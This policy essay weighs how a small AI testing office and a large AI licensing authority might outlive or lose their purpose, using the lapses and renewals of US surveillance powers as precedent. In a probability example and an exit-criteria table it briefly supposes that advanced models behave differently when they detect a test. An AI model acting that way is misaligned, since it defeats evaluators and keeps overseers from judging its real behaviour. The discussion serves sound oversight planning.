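Two hypothetical safety bodies differ in size and powers. The first is a testing office with 200 researchers and no legal powers. It examines models that companies lend it, much as the British and American bodies do. The second is a licensing authority with 2,000 staff, and companies need its permission to train the most capable models. Its inspectors can enter data centres, and anyone who owns or rents out large numbers of advanced chips must report who is using them.

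| | Testing office | Licensing authority |
|---|---|---|
| General assets | Researchers, secure computers, a reputation for accuracy | Inspectors, the right to demand records, data on who uses computing power |
| Specific assets | Tests for particular dangers, such as help with nerve agents | Size limits for training, methods for detecting secret training |
| Possible work on crime | Testing whether models help fraudsters | Giving computing records to the police |
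| On foreign models | Comparing them with domestic ones | Blocking or delaying them |
| On online content | Measuring how well software spots fake videos | Setting rules for what licensed models may produce |
| On industrial promotion | Certifying domestic products | Giving domestic companies faster licences |

The testing office would most likely take on work on foreign models, crime and industrial promotion, because existing bodies already took on all three while the danger was growing. The licensing authority would probably start with crime, because the police could use its computing records immediately and few politicians would want to defend keeping a fraudster's records private. It might then move on to online content, since a minister who disliked models' answers to voters could ask for a new licence condition without passing a new law.

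General assets make an institution worth keeping, but general legal powers are also a reason to worry. A building that might hide a secret training run may also store people's emails and medical records, so an inspector searching for the training run could find those too. In November 2026 more than two dozen advocacy groups warned that AI is making it cheaper for the government to compile and analyse Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. A licensing authority with AI experts, inspectors and large databases would be unusually well equipped to compile and analyse that data.

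### What the three views predict

| | Testing office | Licensing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Announces new dangers shortly before budget decisions | Proposes new kinds of licence, but refuses work that could cause a scandal |
| Continued usefulness | Ministers and companies ask for new tests, and it drops the old ones | Other departments ask for its help, and it gives up inspectors it no longer needs |
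| Securitization | Ministers cite its findings when they call foreign models a threat to the nation | Legislators accept emergency powers over AI and leave them in place |

The self-preservation view probably fits the testing office less well than it fitted the CIA. A specialist on Soviet tank production had few other places to work in 1992, whereas a good AI researcher could probably earn more at a company. If the work became dull, many of the staff might leave, and the office could shrink without anyone deciding to close it. After a stall, though, the companies might be cutting jobs too, which would give the office's researchers more reason to defend it.

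The licensing authority would have more to protect. Its lawyers and inspectors would have built careers around its rules, and large developers might want to keep the licences because small competitors would struggle to get them. Niskanen expected a bureau's suppliers to defend it, and in this case the companies it regulated might defend it too. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether the licences were still protecting anyone.

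### Why the Soviet comparison fails

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its flag came down over the Kremlin, its republics became separate countries, and even officials who worried about Russia agreed that the old enemy no longer existed. An AI danger might end without such a visible event. Experts would disagree about whether a safety method worked, and several years of calm would not settle the question.

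Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the danger remains. If it does, testers have a 20 percent chance each year of finding a clear sign of it, and they never raise a false alarm. After ten years without a sign, the government should still put the chance that the danger remains at about 10 percent. If advanced models behave better when they detect a test, the testers' chance might be only 5 percent a year. After ten years without a sign, the chance that the danger remains would then be about 37 percent.

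The danger could also come back much faster than a Soviet army could have. Russia needed years to rebuild forces that could threaten its neighbours, and other countries could watch by satellite as it did so. A stall in AI might end because one company found a better training method, which it would have commercial reasons to keep secret.

Another difference is that AI companies are both the likely source of the danger and the main source of information about it. The CIA could photograph Soviet missiles without Moscow's permission, but the testing office sees only the models that companies lend it. A company that wanted the office closed could stop lending it models and then point out that the office had found nothing recently. The licensing authority could demand access but would still depend on developers to explain how their systems worked.

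### The danger of closing a body too early

Because of these differences, closing a safety body too early is at least as serious a risk as keeping it open after it is no longer needed. The people who stood to gain from closing it would be few and well organised, and they could afford to hire experts. They might also sincerely believe the danger was over. Legislators should discount claims both from the agency, which has a reason to exaggerate the threat, and from the companies it inspects, which have a reason to play it down.

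Rebuilding would take time, and an AI body might have far less warning than NATO, which had fifteen years between closing its Atlantic command and deciding to set up another. Suppose progress stalled, and then the length of cyber tasks AI could complete began doubling every five months again, roughly the British institute's estimate for early 2026. If a government took two years from that point to hire and equip new testers, models could by the end complete tasks about 28 times as long as at the start.

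A testing office is also cheap to keep. Suppose it costs £60 million a year, roughly the low estimate for the British institute, and not having it when it was needed would allow £10 billion of damage. Keeping it is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is more than 0.6 percent a year. If the office would prevent the damage only one time in ten, that chance has to be above 6 percent, which is much harder to argue after a long quiet period.

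The same calculation would make the licensing authority look better than it is, because most of the burden it imposes doesn't appear in its budget. Companies spend money on applications and delay products. People whose data it can see lose some privacy, and a government that wants to punish a developer can easily use the authority to do it. Closing the authority after a halt could still do more harm than keeping it, because each country would be unsure whether the others were still complying.

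The two bodies are therefore likely to fail in different ways. A small office without legal powers can easily lose its funding, and young agencies are often shut down, as Lewis found. An authority with licences, inspectors and a large staff is more likely to last too long, so a single rule for winding up both would probably be wrong for one of them.

### What expiry dates did to American surveillance powers

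Sunset clauses are the obvious safeguard, and the United States has long used them on surveillance powers. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave the government three powers with expiry dates. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let it obtain a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to an intelligence or terrorism investigation. Another provision let investigators keep wiretapping a target who changed phones. A third, passed in 2004, allowed surveillance of foreigners suspected of terrorism whom investigators could not link to any foreign group.

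Congress originally set the powers to expire at the end of 2005. It then extended them at least eight times, once for only five weeks, according to *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021). The deadline was most useful in 2015, two years after the press revealed that the National Security Agency was using Section 215 to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The controversy delayed renewal, the powers lapsed for a day, and Congress restored them with new limits.

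The provisions lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The Senate had passed a 77-day extension, but the House of Representatives left Washington without voting on it, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed the provisions as expired four years later. Congress had failed to agree on reforms, and the powers expired automatically without a renewal, even though Congress had not decided that terrorism was over.

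Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a similar history, with higher stakes. After 2001, President George W. Bush's administration secretly collected international communications without following the usual court procedures, and in 2008 Congress passed Section 702 to authorize this kind of collection. It lets the agencies obtain foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate court order for each target. They had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect the messages Americans send to those targets, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant.

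Congress has set a new expiry date at every renewal of Section 702 and has usually changed the law at the same time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). In the April 2024 renewal, Congress banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target and tightened the rules for FBI searches. But it also let the agencies use Section 702 to gather intelligence on drug trafficking, and required more kinds of business to help them, including many that simply have access to communications equipment. It exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) called the range of organisations the government could now compel "dizzying".

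A sunset clause lets critics try to narrow a power when it comes up for renewal, but the agencies' supporters can try to widen it in the same bill. A licensing authority could come out of its first renewal with stricter limits on its inspections and a new role in fighting online fraud.

### A law that expired while surveillance continued

The 2024 renewal of Section 702 lasted only two years. In April 2026 Republicans blocked a five-year extension and an 18-month one, many of them because they wanted more protection for Americans' privacy. Congress then extended the law for ten days, as CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension* reports. The latest renewal added 45 more, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

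In June the House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198, and Section 702, which officials called vital to preventing terrorism, expired on the 12th. Democrats had refused to support the extension because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing finance official with no known national security experience, as acting intelligence director, according to Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). An AI body could likewise lose its powers over a dispute that had little to do with the threat, even while models were becoming more dangerous.

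The lapse has so far changed little. A court had approved another year of collection in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the law lets existing orders run until they expire. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. In November Jay Clayton, by then Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal because companies might stop cooperating, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* quotes an earlier warning from Senator Chuck Grassley that lawsuits might interrupt collection.

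This grace period is a good idea for an AI licensing authority. If its powers lapsed during a political quarrel, existing licences and inspections could continue for, say, nine months while legislators decided what they wanted. The disadvantage is that legislators would find it easier to ignore a deadline without immediate consequences.

By early December Congress had still not settled the matter. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought Section 702 could pass that year only as part of a larger bill. The groups that wrote the November letter objected that this would deny legislators a proper debate and a separate vote on whether the FBI should need a warrant. The annual defence bill was one candidate, but Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that it might fail for the first time in decades. A legislature could require a separate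 vote on each renewal of an AI body's powers, though a later majority could usually waive the requirement.

Legislators also need to know how a power has worked before they renew it. In October two Democratic senators complained that the administration had not released the court's March ruling on Section 702, which the law required it to publish or summarise by 13 September. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, Wired had reported that the court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records required since 2024. A sunset clause for an AI body would work better if the law required the outside review to be published several months before the vote and barred renewal of the powers until it was.

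### Tying powers to a stated purpose

A law can also limit how officials use a power. Legislators might let the licensing authority enter a data centre only to look for unlicensed training and bar it from passing on anything else it found, except evidence of an immediate danger to life. Germany's Constitutional Court imposed a similar limit on the BND in 1999.

Section 702 shows two weaknesses of this safeguard. One is that the legislature can expand the purpose, as Congress did when it added drug trafficking. Legislators are entitled to do that, but they should have to say openly that they are giving the power a new use.

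The other weakness is that somebody has to check what the agency does. The FBI's published count of searches for Americans' information fell 94 percent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Tighter approval rules probably helped, and each approaching renewal may have given the bureau a reason to adopt them. But Goitein said the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number could be much higher. If the reports about the March ruling are right, some uses of the filters should have counted as searches. A licensing authority would need records of every inspection and every query of its computing data, kept by a system that its staff could not switch off.

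A narrow purpose can also make a body useless while the threat remains. Suppose the law lets the authority inspect only training runs above a certain size, and researchers then learn to build dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power. The authority would be inspecting the wrong companies until the threshold was lowered. It needs a quick way to request that change, but the legislature should approve it, because an authority that could lower its own threshold could expand its own mission.

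### Exit criteria

Neither set of American powers had criteria for deciding when the danger had passed. They came up for review on fixed dates, and legislators argued afresh each time. A government could instead write down in advance what evidence would justify winding up an AI body. The numbers in this table are only illustrative.

| Scenario | Possible criterion | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
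| Technical fix | Outside teams with full access spend three years trying to make the most capable systems behave dangerously, and fail | Systems may behave differently during tests |
| Stall | Models show no improvement for three years on tests that developers have never seen | A company may be hiding its best model |
| Halt | Inspectors can account for nearly all advanced chips, and other countries' inspectors agree | A new method may need fewer chips |

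Agreeing in advance on criteria for closing the body would make it harder for the body to demand ever more proof of safety as its review approached, and harder for companies to claim the threat had passed after one good year. But the criteria could be badly wrong, because the people writing them would be guessing about systems that did not yet exist. Reviewers should therefore be able to recommend keeping the body even if the criteria had been met, but they should have to publish their reasons.

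Suitable judges would be hard to find, because most people who understand advanced models well enough work for an AI company, a safety body or a group that campaigns on the subject. A panel could include some of them for their knowledge but give the votes to people from elsewhere, such as retired judges, auditors and scientists from other fields. The panel would also need its own access to models and records, or it would be judging the body on evidence the body had selected.

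The German interception orders that lapsed in 1998 are a modest precedent for judging a power by its results. That test would work for the licensing authority's computing records if police were using them against crime. It would work less well for the search for secret training, because inspections that find nothing may still be deterring it.

### What should happen to the powers and the records

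When a body closes, its powers and data can end with it or move elsewhere. The testing office is the easier case. A national measurement laboratory could take over its researchers, computers and tests, and keep a small group practised in examining new models. If the danger never returned, little effort would have been wasted, and the transfer would give nobody new power over the public.

Transferring the licensing authority's powers would be riskier. If the police received its computing records, they could investigate any crime using data that companies had handed over to prevent a catastrophe. It would be safer to delete most of the records and let the power to collect new ones expire. Restoring the powers would then require a vote, but the government could keep the technical manuals and a draft law so that legislators could act within days if the danger came back.

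Deleting old training records has a drawback too, because they might help investigators trace a dangerous model that somebody had kept after a halt, or prove that a country had cheated years earlier. A court could hold a sealed copy for a fixed period and open it only for that kind of inquiry.

The law that closes the authority also has to cover unfinished work. The surveillance powers that lapsed in 2020 remained available for investigations that had begun before the deadline and for offences that might have occurred before it. Such an exception is reasonable for a case already under way, but without a final date it can keep a power in force for years.

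A government may also try to recreate an expired power on its own authority. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. The collection that led to Section 702 had begun outside the usual legal procedures. If legislators want data centre inspections to end, letting the law expire may not be enough, and they may have to forbid inspections unless a new law authorises them.
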